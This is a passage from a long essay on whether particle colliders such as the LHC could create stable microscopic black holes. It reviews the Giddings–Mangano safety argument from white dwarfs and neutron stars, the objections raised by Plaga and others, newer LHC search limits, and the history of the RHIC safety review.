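In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed a way it could fail, in *The Hierarchy Problem and New Dimensions at a Millimeter*. In their proposal, space has extra dimensions, each curled up to a small size, and gravity spreads into them while matter and the other forces do not. Gravity looks weak over long distances because the extra dimensions dilute it. At distances shorter than their size, the gravitational force between two particles grows as $1/r^{D-2}$ instead of $1/r^2$, where $D$ is the total number of dimensions, including time.

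Let $M_D$ be the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, relate it to the size $R_D$ of the extra dimensions by

$$\frac{M_4^2}{M_D^2} \approx (M_D R_D)^{D-4},$$

where $M_4$ is the corresponding energy without extra dimensions, about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ TeV. (The formula measures length in units of inverse energy, in which 1/TeV is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ metres.) If $M_D$ is 1 TeV, two extra dimensions would each be about half a millimetre in size, and three would be a few nanometres. A single one would be so large that people would have noticed it, unless space is strongly curved, or "warped", along it.

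If $M_D$ were near 1 TeV, two quarks at the LHC could come close enough to form a black hole. Giddings and Scott Thomas explored this in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*. Nobody has found evidence of extra dimensions, but physicists could no longer rule out black holes at the LHC just because gravity is weak.

### Two reasons to expect instant decay

In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit radiation, now called Hawking radiation. Smaller black holes are hotter and lose mass faster, so a microscopic one should vanish almost at once. Known black holes are heavier than the Sun and far too cold for astronomers to detect this radiation.

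Hawking's original derivation also has a weakness, because it uses waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. Giddings and Mangano describe later derivations that avoid these waves and reach the same result. Theorists have also found that a region of fluid that traps sound, much as a black hole traps light, should give off equivalent radiation.

A separate argument for decay doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. The electron is stable, for example, because electric charge is conserved and no lighter particle has any. A black hole made from two quarks or gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) would have only the conserved quantities of those particles, so it could always decay back into particles of the same kind. The rates of formation and decay are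 linked, so a hole that forms easily should also decay easily. Giddings and Mangano put the lifetime at about $10^{-27}$ seconds, in which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

Collisions might instead make black holes in pairs, carrying opposite amounts of some new conserved quantity. Ellis and colleagues point out that only the lightest such hole would have to be stable. If it absorbed ordinary matter, it would immediately radiate the extra energy away, so it could not grow.

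Both arguments are strong but theoretical, and there is no complete quantum theory of gravity to check them against. A few physicists had suggested that Hawking radiation might depend on unknown details of physics at very short distances. Giddings and Mangano thought this contradicted basic quantum principles, but they still asked what would happen if black holes didn't decay.

### How many LHCs nature has already run

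Ellis and colleagues estimate that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth, equivalent to about $10^5$ LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is about $10^9$ for the Sun and, as already mentioned, $10^{31}$ for the visible universe.

If all these cosmic rays were nuclei with $A$ nucleons instead of protons, there would be fewer collisions by a factor of about $A$. A nucleus needs $A$ times as much energy as a proton for its nucleons to collide at LHC energies, and the number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as the inverse square of that energy. About $1/A^2$ as many cosmic rays would therefore have enough energy, but each would bring $A$ nucleons that can collide. Giddings and Mangano use a slightly lower flux and get about $10^{22}/A$ collisions on the Earth. Even if every cosmic ray were iron, with $A = 56$, that would be nearly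 a thousand LHC programmes' worth of collisions.

The number of collisions was nearly all that mattered for vacuum decay, but a black hole could damage the Earth or the Sun only if it stopped inside. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would start out at nearly the speed of light, and whether it stopped would depend mostly on its electric charge.

### Charged holes would stop

Most black holes from proton collisions should start out charged, because quarks are. Two up quarks have a combined charge of $+4/3$, an up and a down quark $+1/3$, and two down quarks $-2/3$.

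A fast charged object loses energy to the electrons and nuclei it passes, at a rate that depends on its charge and speed, not on what is inside it. Physicists have measured this loss for muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Giddings and Mangano therefore treat a charged black hole as a very heavy muon. In rock and metal of the Earth's average density, it would lose about 60 MeV per centimetre at a Lorentz factor of 10,000, and about 11 MeV per centimetre once the factor fell below 1,000.

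At these rates the Earth would stop singly charged holes of up to about 7 TeV. Heavier ones could pass right through, since a 14 TeV hole would need more than 20,000 kilometres of such material to stop it and the Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across. The Sun's core is much denser and would stop holes well above 100 TeV, far heavier than any the LHC could make.

If the LHC can make stable charged black holes, billions of natural ones should therefore have collected in the Earth and the Sun, yet we see no effect on either. If those holes are growing too slowly to notice, a hole from the LHC would grow just as slowly, and the natural ones have already had up to several billion years to grow.

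Other stars like the Sun have received the same bombardment, and their survival is not subject to the observation selection effect.

### Neutral holes would pass through

A black hole without electric charge could interact with matter only through gravity, and only with particles that came extremely close. Giddings and Mangano estimate that such a black hole would hit about one particle while passing through the Earth.

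They calculate that stopping a neutral hole of 7 to 14 TeV would take between about $10^{14}$ and $4 \times 10^{16}$ grams of matter per square centimetre along its path, depending on the hole's mass and the number of dimensions. A line through the centre of the Earth crosses about $10^{10}$ grams per square centimetre, and one through the Sun's core a few times $10^{12}$. Nearly all neutral holes made by cosmic rays would therefore have escaped from both, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun through a large number of past collisions does not show that such holes are harmless.

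Most neutral holes made at the LHC would escape too. The two quarks rarely have equal and opposite momenta, so the hole would usually leave faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. But a small fraction would be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them, so the dangerous case is a stable, neutral hole made almost at rest.

### Why stable and neutral is an odd combination

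A charged black hole would normally lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism. The strong electric field around the hole creates pairs of particles and antiparticles, and the hole absorbs whichever has the opposite charge to its own and repels the other. The Schwinger mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so whatever prevented Hawking radiation would probably also prevent the loss of charge. The hole would then stay charged, and the survival of the Sun and similar stars would be good evidence that it was harmless.

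Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which holes lose their charge but don't decay, though they see one possible loophole. The Schwinger mechanism takes place entirely outside the horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, whereas Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. If physicists have misunderstood something about the horizon, the Schwinger mechanism might work without Hawking radiation. For the hole to survive, the separate argument that it can decay back into particles like those that formed it would also have to be wrong.

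Ellis and colleagues add that even a neutral hole would become positively charged as it crossed the Earth, because it would absorb protons more readily than electrons, which are much lighter. This is a less convincing reason to expect the hole to stop. A hole that hits only about one particle per crossing has little chance to pick up charge, and Giddings and Mangano note that a positive hole would attract more electrons, which would tend to neutralise it.

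### How fast a trapped hole would grow

Suppose that the Earth did trap a stable, neutral hole. It would fall back and forth through the planet and absorb whatever came within a capture radius $r_c$. At speed $v$, through matter of density $\rho$, its mass would grow at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \pi r_c^2 \rho v.$$

At first the hole would be far smaller than an atom. It could absorb a nucleus only if its gravity overcame the electric forces holding the nucleus in place in the surrounding material. Once its capture radius exceeded the size of an atom, the hole would draw in many atoms at a time. From that point, Giddings and Mangano treat the Earth's interior as a fluid that flows into the hole without friction.

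The growth time depends mainly on the size of the extra dimensions. While the capture radius is smaller than they are, the hole pulls with the stronger, higher-dimensional gravity. Beyond that, it has only ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for so small a mass. For $M_D = 1$ TeV, Giddings and Mangano's equations give the following times:

| Total dimensions | Size of extra dimensions | Time to reach atomic size | Time to grow large |
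|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 millimetres | about 75 minutes | tens of thousands of years |
| 7 | 4 nanometres | about 10,000 years | 6 billion years |
| 8 to 11 | 0.01 nanometres or less | about 300 billion years | longer still |

In seven dimensions the time rises with $M_D$, to 94 billion years at 5 TeV. In eight or more dimensions, Giddings and Mangano put the time on the order of a hundred billion years, although their equation gives 310 billion. The extra dimensions are then smaller than an atom, so the hole has to rely on ordinary gravity for the last part of its growth even to atomic size. At that point the hole would weigh about 100,000 tonnes and absorb only about a tenth of a gram per year.

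These times are meant to be the shortest possible. Giddings and Mangano assume that the hole absorbs all of every nucleus it captures and never slows below the escape velocity while it is smaller than an atom. They also considered whether radiation from infalling matter could limit the hole's growth by pushing other matter away, but found no evidence that it would be strong enough and left it out.

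With seven or more dimensions, the Sun would therefore reach the end of its life before a hole did any serious damage, or at about the same time in the fastest case. The six-dimensional case is much less reassuring, because the damage would take only tens of thousands of years, a very short time compared with the Earth's future.

Strong warping can also make growth fast. In an extreme five-dimensional case, which Giddings and Mangano call finely tuned, ordinary gravity applies only beyond 0.2 millimetres, just below the 2008 experimental limit. The capture radius would reach 0.02 millimetres in about five milliseconds. The hole would then weigh only a tenth of a gram and would need at least about another 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

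More generally, Giddings and Mangano find that a microscopic black hole would take more than 3 billion years to grow if ordinary gravity takes over at a distance of less than about 20 nanometres.

### What the LHC has found

The LHC's experiments have looked for black holes that decay as expected. A black hole with a mass well above $M_D$ should evaporate into many energetic particles that travel in all directions. The CMS experiment searched its 2016 to 2018 data for such events and found no excess. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) excludes these black holes below masses of 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model and the number of dimensions.

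A hole with a mass close to $M_D$, called a quantum black hole, should instead break up into just two particles before it has time to evaporate. The ATLAS experiment looked for an electron or a muon opposite a jet (a narrow spray of particles from a quark or gluon), using collisions at 13.6 TeV from 2022 to 2024. Above a combined mass of 5 TeV, it expected about 1.5 electron events and 3.1 muon events from ordinary processes, and found one and three. *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (2026) excludes quantum black holes below 8.6 TeV for two extra dimensions and 9.4 TeV for six, the strongest limits so far. For one warped dimension the limit is 7.2 TeV. ATLAS also searched for a photon opposite a jet, and *Search for high-mass resonances in photon-jet final states* (2026) reports weaker limits of 7.5 TeV for unwarped extra dimensions and 5.3 TeV for a warped one.

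These searches look for the products of a black hole's decay, so none of them directly tests the dangerous case, which is a stable black hole. If it were also neutral, it would cross the detector unseen.

A search that doesn't depend on whether black holes decay is more useful here. If gravity becomes strong at TeV energies, some collisions should produce gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. These would escape into the extra dimensions and leave a single jet with nothing to balance its momentum. *Projected sensitivity to the ADD large extra dimensions model* (2026) lists the lower limits on $M_D$ that ATLAS found by looking for such jets: 11.2 TeV for two extra dimensions, 8.5 for three, 7.1 for four and 5.9 for six.

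Giddings and Mangano take $3M_D$ as a cautious estimate of the smallest mass at which a true black hole can form. With the ATLAS limits on $M_D$, that minimum is about 34 TeV for two extra dimensions and about 18 TeV for six, both above the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. If the estimate is right, the LHC cannot make such black holes in unwarped models with these numbers of extra dimensions.

The estimate could be wrong, since nobody has a reliable theory of objects between $M_D$ and $3M_D$. But a higher $M_D$ also means slower growth. In six dimensions the growth time increases as $M_D^2$, so at 11.2 TeV it would be several million years instead of tens of thousands.

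The ATLAS limits do not cover warped models, and several million years is much shorter than the Earth's remaining lifetime. To rule out the fast-growing cases, Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes.

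## White dwarfs and neutron stars as tests for neutral black holes

The remaining case is a stable, electrically neutral black hole that could consume the Earth within a few million years or less. Testing this case requires stars dense enough to stop the black holes that cosmic rays would make. A white dwarf is the remnant of a Sun-like star and packs about the Sun's mass into the Earth's volume. A neutron star is a collapsed star about 10 kilometres in radius and as dense as an atomic nucleus. Giddings and Mangano calculated whether these stars would stop neutral black holes, how many black holes they would have collected, and how soon the black holes would have destroyed the stars.

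### Two ranges that overlap

A hole's growth depends mainly on the crossover radius $R_C$, the distance beyond which gravity follows its ordinary law. Growth becomes slow once a hole's reach extends past it. For this slow stage, the equations in the paper simplify to

$$t \approx \frac{2c_s}{\pi\lambda G\rho R_C},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the surrounding matter, $c_s$ is the speed of sound in it, $G$ is Newton's constant, and $\lambda$ is a number between about 4 and 18 that depends on how compressible the matter is.

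In the Earth, sound travels at about 5 kilometres per second and $\lambda$ is about 4. With a crossover radius of 200 ångströms (20 nanometres, or roughly 200 atoms across), the formula gives about 3.6 billion years. The preceding stage, in which the hole gains a great deal of mass while its reach barely changes, takes about as long. The Sun has about five billion years left, so if the crossover radius is below 200 ångströms, the Sun will die before a hole can do the Earth serious harm.

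A white dwarf is millions of times denser than the Earth, but sound travels only about 800 times faster in it, and its matter is easier to compress. For the same crossover radius, a black hole therefore grows about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. Even with a crossover radius of 15 ångströms, it would destroy the star within about five million years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which should already have been destroyed if the crossover radius were above 15 ångströms.

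So at least one of the two arguments applies at every crossover radius, and both apply between 15 and 200 ångströms. Ord and colleagues cite the paper as a good example of limiting a risk through several sub-arguments. Outside the overlap, though, only one argument applies, so the other can't back it up.

Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth of black holes in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. If black holes grow more slowly everywhere than the model predicts, the white dwarfs survive, but so does the Earth. An error in the growth model would be dangerous only if it slowed growth in white dwarfs several thousand times more than in the Earth. The argument also depends on white dwarfs trapping black holes in the first place, and an error in that assumption would not be offset in the same way.

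### Stopping a hole that feels only gravity

A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray can have a Lorentz factor of about 45,000. For a white dwarf with the Sun's mass to capture it, the black hole has to slow to less than the star's escape velocity, about 2% of the speed of light, before it comes out the other side.

A neutral black hole slows down by deflecting particles, which reduces its momentum, and by absorbing them, which adds mass but no momentum. Giddings and Mangano took the worst case, in which the hole deflects nothing and keeps all the energy it absorbs. Its momentum then stays constant, so the star can hold it only once it has become about two million times heavier, which is still less than a ten-trillionth of a gram.

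Whether this happens depends on the column density, the mass of matter per square centimetre along the hole's path. The table gives the column densities needed, in units of $10^{15}$ grams per square centimetre.

| Total dimensions | To stop a 7 TeV hole | To stop a 14 TeV hole |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 40.0 |

In the same units, the amount along a path through the centre of a white dwarf is 13 for a star of one solar mass, 21 at 1.1 solar masses and 38 at 1.2. For a path through the centre of the Earth, it is 0.00001. The stellar figures are uncertain by about 10%. The amounts needed might be up to 25% higher than those in the table, though Giddings and Mangano expected them to be lower.

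In five or six dimensions, a white dwarf with the Sun's mass would stop any black hole the LHC could make. In seven, stopping the heaviest holes takes a star of about 1.1 solar masses, and the margin is only 4%, which is less than the uncertainty. This hardly matters, because a seven-dimensional hole heavier than 6 TeV would take more than 20 billion years to consume the Earth, and an ordinary white dwarf easily stops the lighter ones. In eight or more dimensions, the heaviest holes could escape from any of these stars, but they would grow even more slowly inside the Earth.

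### How many holes a white dwarf would collect

Cosmic rays have to reach the star with enough energy left. A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle, and the particle radiates energy as it turns. A proton that approaches at right angles to the star's magnetic axis arrives at the surface with at most

$$E_{\max} \approx 3.6\times10^{18}\ {\rm eV}\times\frac{5{,}000\ {\rm km}}{R}\times\left(\frac{10^6\ {\rm gauss}}{B}\right)^2,$$

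however much energy it started with. Here $R$ is the star's radius and $B$ is the field at its magnetic pole. Because the calculation uses cosmic rays of up to about $10^{20}$ electronvolts, it needs stars with fields below a few times $10^5$ gauss. Iron nuclei lose energy less readily, and their limit is about 20 times higher.

The number of holes also depends on how many of the cosmic rays are protons. Giddings and Mangano calculated the rate for pure protons and for pure iron, although the data already ruled out both. For a white dwarf 5,400 kilometres in radius, these are the numbers of holes of at least 14 TeV that cosmic rays would make every million years:

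| Total dimensions | All protons | All iron |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 million | 7,300 |
| 6 | 5.9 million | 21,000 |
| 7 | 10 million | 38,000 |

They chose cautious inputs here too, counting only collisions in which the particles pass within half a black-hole radius of each other and ignoring cosmic rays above the highest energy in the data. If the Auger observatory had overestimated all its energies by 20%, the iron rates would fall by a little more than half. In a much harsher test, they assumed that half of each collision's energy escapes instead of going into the hole. The iron rates then drop to between 35 and 135 per million years. But in that case the LHC could not make 14 TeV holes, because its collisions would lose half their energy too.

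Some holes would enter near the edge of the star, cross too little matter and escape. For the heaviest holes, Giddings and Mangano estimated that only about 10% of cosmic rays arrive steeply enough for the star to stop the holes in six dimensions, and 2% in seven. Even with these losses, and even if every cosmic ray were iron, the star would collect more than 5,000 holes in ten million years.

A trapped hole would then destroy the star within 80 million years, the figure for the heaviest holes in seven dimensions. In six dimensions the same equations give less than a thousand years. Heavier white dwarfs would disappear correspondingly sooner because they are denser at the centre, by a factor of two at 1.1 solar masses and four at 1.2.

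### The eight stars

Giddings and Mangano listed eight white dwarfs with suitable masses, fields and ages. Astronomers infer the masses from surface gravity, which they measure from a star's spectrum, and the fields from the splitting and polarisation of spectral lines. They infer the ages from temperature and mass, because a white dwarf has stopped burning fuel and cools over time.

| Star | Mass (Suns) | Magnetic field (gauss) | Age (years) |
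|---|---|---|---|
| WD0346−011 | 1.25 | below 120,000 | about 100 million |
| WD1022−301 | 1.2 | below 120,000 | at least 100 million |
| WD1724−359 | 1.2 | below 120,000 | about 150 million |
| WD2159−754 | 1.17 | below 30,000 | about 2.5 billion |
| WD0652−563 | 1.16 | below 270,000 | about 100 million |
| WD1236−495 | 1.1 | below 30,000 | at least 1 billion |
| WD2359−434 | 0.98 | about 3,000* | about 1.5 billion |
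| WD2246+223 | 0.97 | 1,500 ± 13,800* | about 1.5 billion |

*Average field along the line of sight.

If the LHC can make stable, neutral black holes of 14 TeV in six dimensions, cosmic rays would also make them when they hit the white dwarf WD1236−495. The star's magnetic field is below 30,000 gauss, which puts $E_{\max}$ above $4\times10^{21}$ electronvolts, so the field has almost no effect on even the most energetic cosmic rays. Stopping a hole takes 6.5 units of column density, and the star has 21. If all cosmic rays are iron, they would make about 21,000 holes per million years, of which 10% arrive steeply enough. About a third of those have a mass and speed within the range that the stopping calculation covers. That leaves roughly 700 trapped holes per million years, or slightly fewer because this star is a little smaller than the one in the calculation. More than half a million would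 be trapped over a billion years, and one would be enough to destroy the star in under a thousand years.

A star that should have trapped half a million deadly black holes cannot have escaped them all by luck, so one well-measured white dwarf would be enough, even though astronomers can only count the stars that survived. Johnson's account of the argument, headed "Eight White Dwarfs and Two Heroes", has eight, and the other seven mainly help guard against measurement errors.

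Such errors do occur. Giddings and Mangano noted that a measurement based on brightness gave a lower mass for WD2159−754, and that astronomers were measuring its distance to settle the question. The six-dimensional case would still hold after a fairly large correction of this kind. If WD1236−495 turned out to have only the Sun's mass, a 14 TeV hole would need half of the star's column density to stop, instead of a third. The heaviest seven-dimensional holes would then escape, but those grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

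### Why neutron stars gave weaker bounds

Neutron stars are far better than white dwarfs at stopping black holes. At their densities, the basic stopping distance is less than a tenth of a millimetre. A hole caught in the crust would sink to the core within seconds or minutes. It would then consume the star in at most about 50 years if spacetime has seven or fewer dimensions, and in about ten million years if it has eleven, the slowest case.

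Neutron stars are a difficult test because few cosmic rays can produce black holes in them. A neutron star has only about three millionths of a white dwarf's surface area, so far fewer cosmic rays hit it. Even the weakest known neutron-star magnetic fields, about $10^8$ gauss, limit most arriving protons to about $2\times10^{17}$ electronvolts, while making the heaviest holes efficiently takes about $5\times10^{18}$ electronvolts. Protons can keep that much energy only if they arrive close to a magnetic pole, which cuts the production rate by a factor of about a thousand.

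Giddings and Mangano avoided the problem of the neutron star's magnetic field by considering binary systems, where the neutron star orbits another star. A cosmic ray heading for the neutron star sometimes hits the companion first. If it makes a neutral hole there, the hole continues in nearly the same direction, and the magnetic field cannot affect it. The neutron star's exposure to these holes depends on how much of its sky the companion covers, and for how long. A very light companion might cover 0.2% of the sky for a billion years, which is equivalent to covering all of it for two million years. Some red giants provide the equivalent of 30 million years of full coverage.

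For eight dimensions and the heaviest holes, a neutron star fully covered by its companion would be hit by 54 holes per million years if all cosmic rays were protons. If only a tenth are protons, a star with two million years of full coverage should have received about ten holes, which is still enough to destroy it. If all are iron, the rate would be lower by a factor of a few hundred, judging by the white-dwarf rates. The expected number of holes would then be below one, so the star's survival would not show that such holes are harmless.

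Neutrinos would solve both problems. They have no charge, so magnetic fields do not slow them, and a neutrino can put all its energy into a collision, whereas a proton's energy is divided among its quarks and gluons. Using a deliberately low estimate of the neutrino flux, Giddings and Mangano calculated that neutrinos would produce between 4,500 and 62,000 black holes per million years on each neutron star. They did not rely completely on this figure, because nobody had yet detected neutrinos of such high energy, and because in some models with extra dimensions neutrinos and quarks are separated in a way that weakens their interactions.

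### Newer data on cosmic rays and neutrinos

In 2008 the data suggested an average mass number of about 5 for cosmic rays below $4\times10^{19}$ electronvolts. Giddings and Mangano expected protons to make up at least a tenth, partly because the most energetic cosmic rays detected by the Pierre Auger Observatory seemed to line up with nearby active galaxies. That correlation weakened as the observatory recorded more events. Its later measurements also show that the average nucleus gets heavier as energy rises above about $2\times10^{18}$ electronvolts.

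The white-dwarf bound is unaffected, because it holds even if the cosmic rays are all iron. The bound from binaries is weaker than it looked. It depends mostly on how many protons remain near $5\times10^{18}$ electronvolts, where they make the heaviest holes most efficiently. If protons made up 1% of the cosmic rays at that energy instead of 10%, the expected number of holes in the two-million-year example would fall from ten to one.

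A heavier mix should also mean fewer neutrinos, since many of them come from protons that collide with the microwave radiation filling space. But the flux that Giddings and Mangano assumed was already below the estimates for sources that emit only iron. KM3NeT, a detector on the floor of the Mediterranean, has since recorded a neutrino of roughly $2\times10^{17}$ electronvolts. If such a neutrino hits a proton at rest, the centre-of-mass energy is about 20 TeV, more than the LHC's 14 TeV. One event gives only a very rough idea of how common such neutrinos are. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, has found none at these energies in more than a decade, but the resulting upper limit on the flux is about a thousand times higher than the assumed flux. So neutrinos with enough energy seem to exist, and the assumed flux is compatible with the data but unconfirmed.

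### Rössler's objection and a second analysis

Otto Rössler, a biochemist and chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, argued in 2008 from his own reading of general relativity that black holes cannot evaporate. The relativity specialists Hermann Nicolai and Domenico Giulini replied that he had misunderstood the theory. The white-dwarf argument would hold even if he were right about evaporation, because its premise is that the holes are stable.

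In *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008) listed everything a small black hole could do. If it radiates strongly, it vanishes, because at first it loses mass at least $10^{30}$ times faster than it could gain it. If it does not radiate and cannot shed charge, it picks up charge from the particles it swallows. They estimated its average charge to be at least 0.16 of an electron's, and calculated that the Sun would stop any black hole with a charge above 0.04 of an electron's.

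That leaves holes that somehow stay neutral. Koch and colleagues considered two rules for how these might grow. In one, a hole absorbs whatever it directly runs into. In the other, the strong force also drags in part of every proton or neutron that the hole touches. Under either rule, dangerous holes would have destroyed white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Under the second, a white dwarf would fail to stop a hole only if the hole absorbed less than a ten-millionth of each particle it touched, and such a hole would take many times the age of the universe to consume the Earth.

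This is a useful check on the growth model, but only a partly independent one. Koch and colleagues took several of their arguments from Giddings and Mangano and thanked Mangano for his comments. (They also describe the slowing of a hole by its own growing mass as missing from the earlier paper, whose stopping calculation in fact depends on it.)

### Plaga's radiating black holes

Plaga (2008) raised the most detailed objection in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. He accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but thought they had overlooked the possibility that a black hole radiates very weakly while it is small and more strongly as it grows. Such a black hole could survive long enough to grow inside the Earth until its radiation was intense enough to push surrounding matter away. It would then stop growing but keep radiating.

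He based this on a theory by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a hole of mass $M$ in a world with one warped extra dimension radiates with a power of

$$P = \frac{\hbar c^6}{15360\pi G^2}\,\frac{M}{M_N^3}.$$

Here $M_N$ is the mass at which the formula meets Hawking's usual one for ordinary space. In Plaga's example, the extra dimension matters at distances below $10^{-7}$ metres and $M_N$ is 190,000 kilograms. The hole reaches a mass of about one kilogram within a few milliseconds, then settles at a power of $5\times10^{16}$ watts. That is equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second, or about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. Near the surface it would look like a continuous nuclear explosion, so Plaga thought a disaster confined to CERN and its surroundings was also possible.

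Plaga calculated that such a hole in a white dwarf would shine about 10,000 times more faintly than the star and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume it. The survival of white dwarfs would therefore not be evidence about whether such holes are dangerous.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that the power was too high by a factor of $10^{23}$. In Hawking's theory the radiation depends on the hole's radius, and a hole $10^{-7}$ metres in radius emits only about a tenth of a microwatt. (Including the factor for five dimensions raises this to about one microwatt, which doesn't affect their conclusion.) They traced the error to Plaga's use of the ordinary relation between mass and radius, which multiplied the Hawking radiation that his scenario had begun by suppressing. In ordinary space, a one-kilogram black hole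 would be some 20 orders of magnitude smaller than his and therefore enormously hotter.

Plaga replied that he had not done what they criticised. He had used Casadio and Harms's formula, and had used the ordinary one only to fix its overall size at $M_N$. That is true, but the difficulty remains because the result depends on the value of $M_N$. Plaga himself allowed a range for it, which in his example runs from 0.54 to about $4\times10^{20}$ kilograms. At the bottom of the range, the formula makes the hole evaporate in less than $10^{-16}$ seconds, long before it could grow. At the top, where a hole behaves as it would in ordinary space, its radiated power never reaches a microwatt. It would then grow just like a stable hole, and the white dwarf evidence would rule it out. The hole would be dangerous only for some values of $M_N$ between these extremes, and Plaga gave no physical reason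 to expect one of those values.

White dwarfs are also more informative about this scenario than Plaga suggested. If one hole is 10,000 times fainter than the star, 10,000 of them would double its brightness, and even if cosmic rays were pure iron, they would supply that many within a few tens of millions of years. Old white dwarfs would then be far too bright for their age. Plaga saw this problem and suggested in a footnote that the holes might merge until only a few were left, but he did not work this out.

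Casadio, Fabi and Harms, who developed the underlying theory, also disagreed with his conclusion. *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009) followed a hole's mass and momentum through time and found that evaporation always outpaces absorption, because the power radiated rises with the mass while the rate of absorption falls. The holes never reach the stage of drawing in whole atoms.

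Plaga pointed out that this result requires $M_N$ to be below about 13,000 kilograms. Casadio and colleagues got their low values by assuming that the extra dimension matters only below one micrometre, whereas experiments at the time allowed up to 44 micrometres. At 44 micrometres, one of their own formulas gives an $M_N$ of 110,000 kilograms. The hole would then last about 0.3 seconds and need only 0.6 milliseconds to reach atomic size. Plaga seems to be right on this point, because Casadio and colleagues showed that growth is harmless for the values they preferred but did not rule out the others.

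The LHC has since run for 16 years without anything like the explosion he described. This is evidence against versions of the scenario with light, common holes, but much weaker evidence against versions with heavy holes. Giddings and Mangano estimated that in eight to eleven dimensions the Earth would trap only about one in 700 to one in 50,000 of the holes the LHC made, and would probably trap none if they were heavier than about 7 TeV.

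### Holes too light for the theory

Plaga's other objection was simpler, and they did not address it in their reply. The stopping calculation assumes that no black hole is lighter than three times $M_D$, the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody has a reliable theory of lighter ones. Plaga argued that lighter holes could form anyway, interact more weakly than the formulas predict, and pass through a white dwarf. He noted that in six dimensions the margin for error is less than a factor of ten. The column densities confirm this. For a 14 TeV hole, the margin is a factor of two in a star with the Sun's mass and six in one of 1.2 solar masses.

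The LHC's results have made this objection more relevant. Given the ATLAS limit of 11.2 TeV on $M_D$ for six unwarped dimensions, any hole the LHC could make in that model would be one of the light ones. A higher $M_D$ also makes the hole smaller and harder to stop. Using 11.2 TeV in the stopping formula raises the column density needed to stop a 14 TeV hole from 6.5 to about 68 in the units used above, nearly twice that of a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses. On the worst-case assumptions, the white dwarf argument no longer applies to this model, in which a trapped hole could consume the Earth in several million years.

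Neutron stars would still stop the hole, since a few metres of matter at the density of their cores would be enough. The higher $M_D$ lowers the production rate by a factor of about ten, but neutrinos would still make around a thousand holes per million years on each star, if their flux is as large as assumed and the usual production formula holds for such light holes. The neutrino argument was only an extra precaution in 2008, but it is now the main astronomical evidence for this case.

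To escape from a neutron star as well, a hole would have to cross some 20 kilometres of nuclear matter without stopping. A hole falling back and forth through the Earth at 11 kilometres per second would take about a million years to pass through as much matter. The comparison is not exact, because the hole could absorb matter more easily at that speed than at nearly the speed of light. Still, a hole that interacted weakly enough to escape from a neutron star would probably also be slow to start growing in the Earth.

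## Why evidence from nature counted for more than theory

Between 1999 and 2008, physicists gave three different answers to the fear that a collider might make a dangerous black hole. The first two relied on theory, and each ran into trouble within about two years. The third relied on white dwarfs and has held up better, although newer LHC results have opened a gap in it. The advantage of evidence from nature over theory is less clear for the other two fears, vacuum decay and strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that theory was not enough to rule out vacuum decay and turned to cosmic rays, but they ended up putting theory first on strangelets.

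### Two versions of the Brookhaven review

In the 2000 version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues treated the Moon's survival as supporting evidence. A disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to be wrong at once, and they thought this was enough to exclude any safety problem at RHIC. Nobody could calculate the behaviour of strange matter precisely, so they trusted theory only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude, as they thought it did for strangelets.

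The first public version, from 1999, relied more on evidence from nature. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) quotes its statement that cosmic rays provide "ample reassurance". The committee also described two of its lunar bounds, of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee refined its calculation, which made each bound ten times stronger. It also dropped the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 he found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

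Dar and colleagues relied less on theory, seeking a limit that did not depend on any account of how strangelets form. They concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that RHIC was safe. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, commenting in *Nature*, saw that a purely theoretical case would not satisfy people. They wrote, in a passage Kent quotes, that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster".

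All of these physicists thought RHIC was safe, but they disagreed about the best reason to think so. By the end, the committee that had counted the iron nuclei hitting the Moon did not think its case depended on that count.

### CERN's third answer on black holes

Johnson follows the black-hole argument through three stages. In 1999 the Brookhaven committee called a collider powerful enough to pose even a remote black-hole danger "a pipe dream". Francesco Calogero, an Italian theorist, thought that most of the colleagues he had consulted about RHIC cared more about public relations than about objectivity, but he too wrote that simple estimates "definitely exclude any such possibility". The committee and Calogero both assumed that space has three dimensions. Other theorists had published a serious alternative in 1998, and by 2001 Giddings was suggesting that the LHC might make a black hole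 every second.

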